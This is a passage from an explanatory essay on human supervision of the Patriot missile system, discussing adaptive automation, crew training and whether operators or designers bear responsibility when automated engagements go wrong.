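Designers could also use adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and computer changes with the situation, rather than choosing simply between semi-automatic and automatic. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which this produced better performance than a fixed division. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, consider the idea for operators who supervise several robotic vehicles. On Patriot, the computer might engage fast, high objects by itself during a heavy attack but still need an operator's consent for anything that could be an aircraft.

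That would make training harder, because crews would have to keep track of more arrangements than the two that already confused people in 2003. It would also depend on the computer sorting the objects correctly, and both engagements may have gone wrong at that step.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens argued in 2000 that designers should consider people's need to take an active part, even if a fully automated system would do better in theory. For a missile battery, this could mean accepting a design that would in theory let a few more missiles through, so that the crew can step in. Whether that is justified depends on the war. Requiring the crew's consent for each engagement makes good sense in airspace like Iraq's in 2003, but much less under a mass attack.

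### Who is responsible when supervision fails?

Those who write training requirements can argue that training gives people real control over the weapon. Hawley and colleagues define meaningful oversight as supervision that is "actual and not theoretical", and an operator who does not understand the weapon cannot provide it. On this view, training also makes it fairer to hold operators responsible, because they know what the system gets wrong and how they should respond.

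Others argue that such requirements let designers and commanders blame the person at the console. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, told Breaking Defense that an inattentive supervisor provides only "the illusion of human judgment". He gave the example of a driver who died when his Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a lorry. Tesla had told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so it could say that this one had not understood the system, although it was predictable that drivers would stop paying attention. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran a programme for automated helicopters, admitted that when designers like him do not know how to do something, they hand control back to a person who may have no chance of success.

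Patriot's history gives the critics considerable support. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of Army assessments and found that people had often dismissed problems with human performance as isolated "training issues" to fix later. Most were never fixed. The Army also classed soldiers' performance in tests as a support matter, separate from the weapon's performance. The Army's board also put the blame on the person at the console when it proposed a reprimand for the tactical director.

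Hawley's account of how the Pentagon buys weapons suggests that this can happen without anyone meaning to blame the crew. Officials settle the requirements at the start, and most serious testing happens near the end of development. By then there is seldom time or money to redesign anything, so the training course has to cover problems that began in the software.

Poor design does not always excuse the operator. The design of the console is a poor excuse for firing without permission, which is what Iran said the operator who shot down the Ukrainian airliner did. Blame is harder to assign when the crew followed its training and the machine was wrong.

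An army could settle many of these cases before a war by testing well-trained crews on the weapon's known errors, with the displays, links and time they would have in service. Suppose 20 crews each face a friendly jet labelled as a missile, and 15 fire. The army would then know that the weapon needs a different display, control or rule, and it could hardly blame the next crew for doing what most well-trained crews do. If 19 of the 20 held fire and also engaged the real missiles in time, the army could much more fairly ask why the other crew had not.
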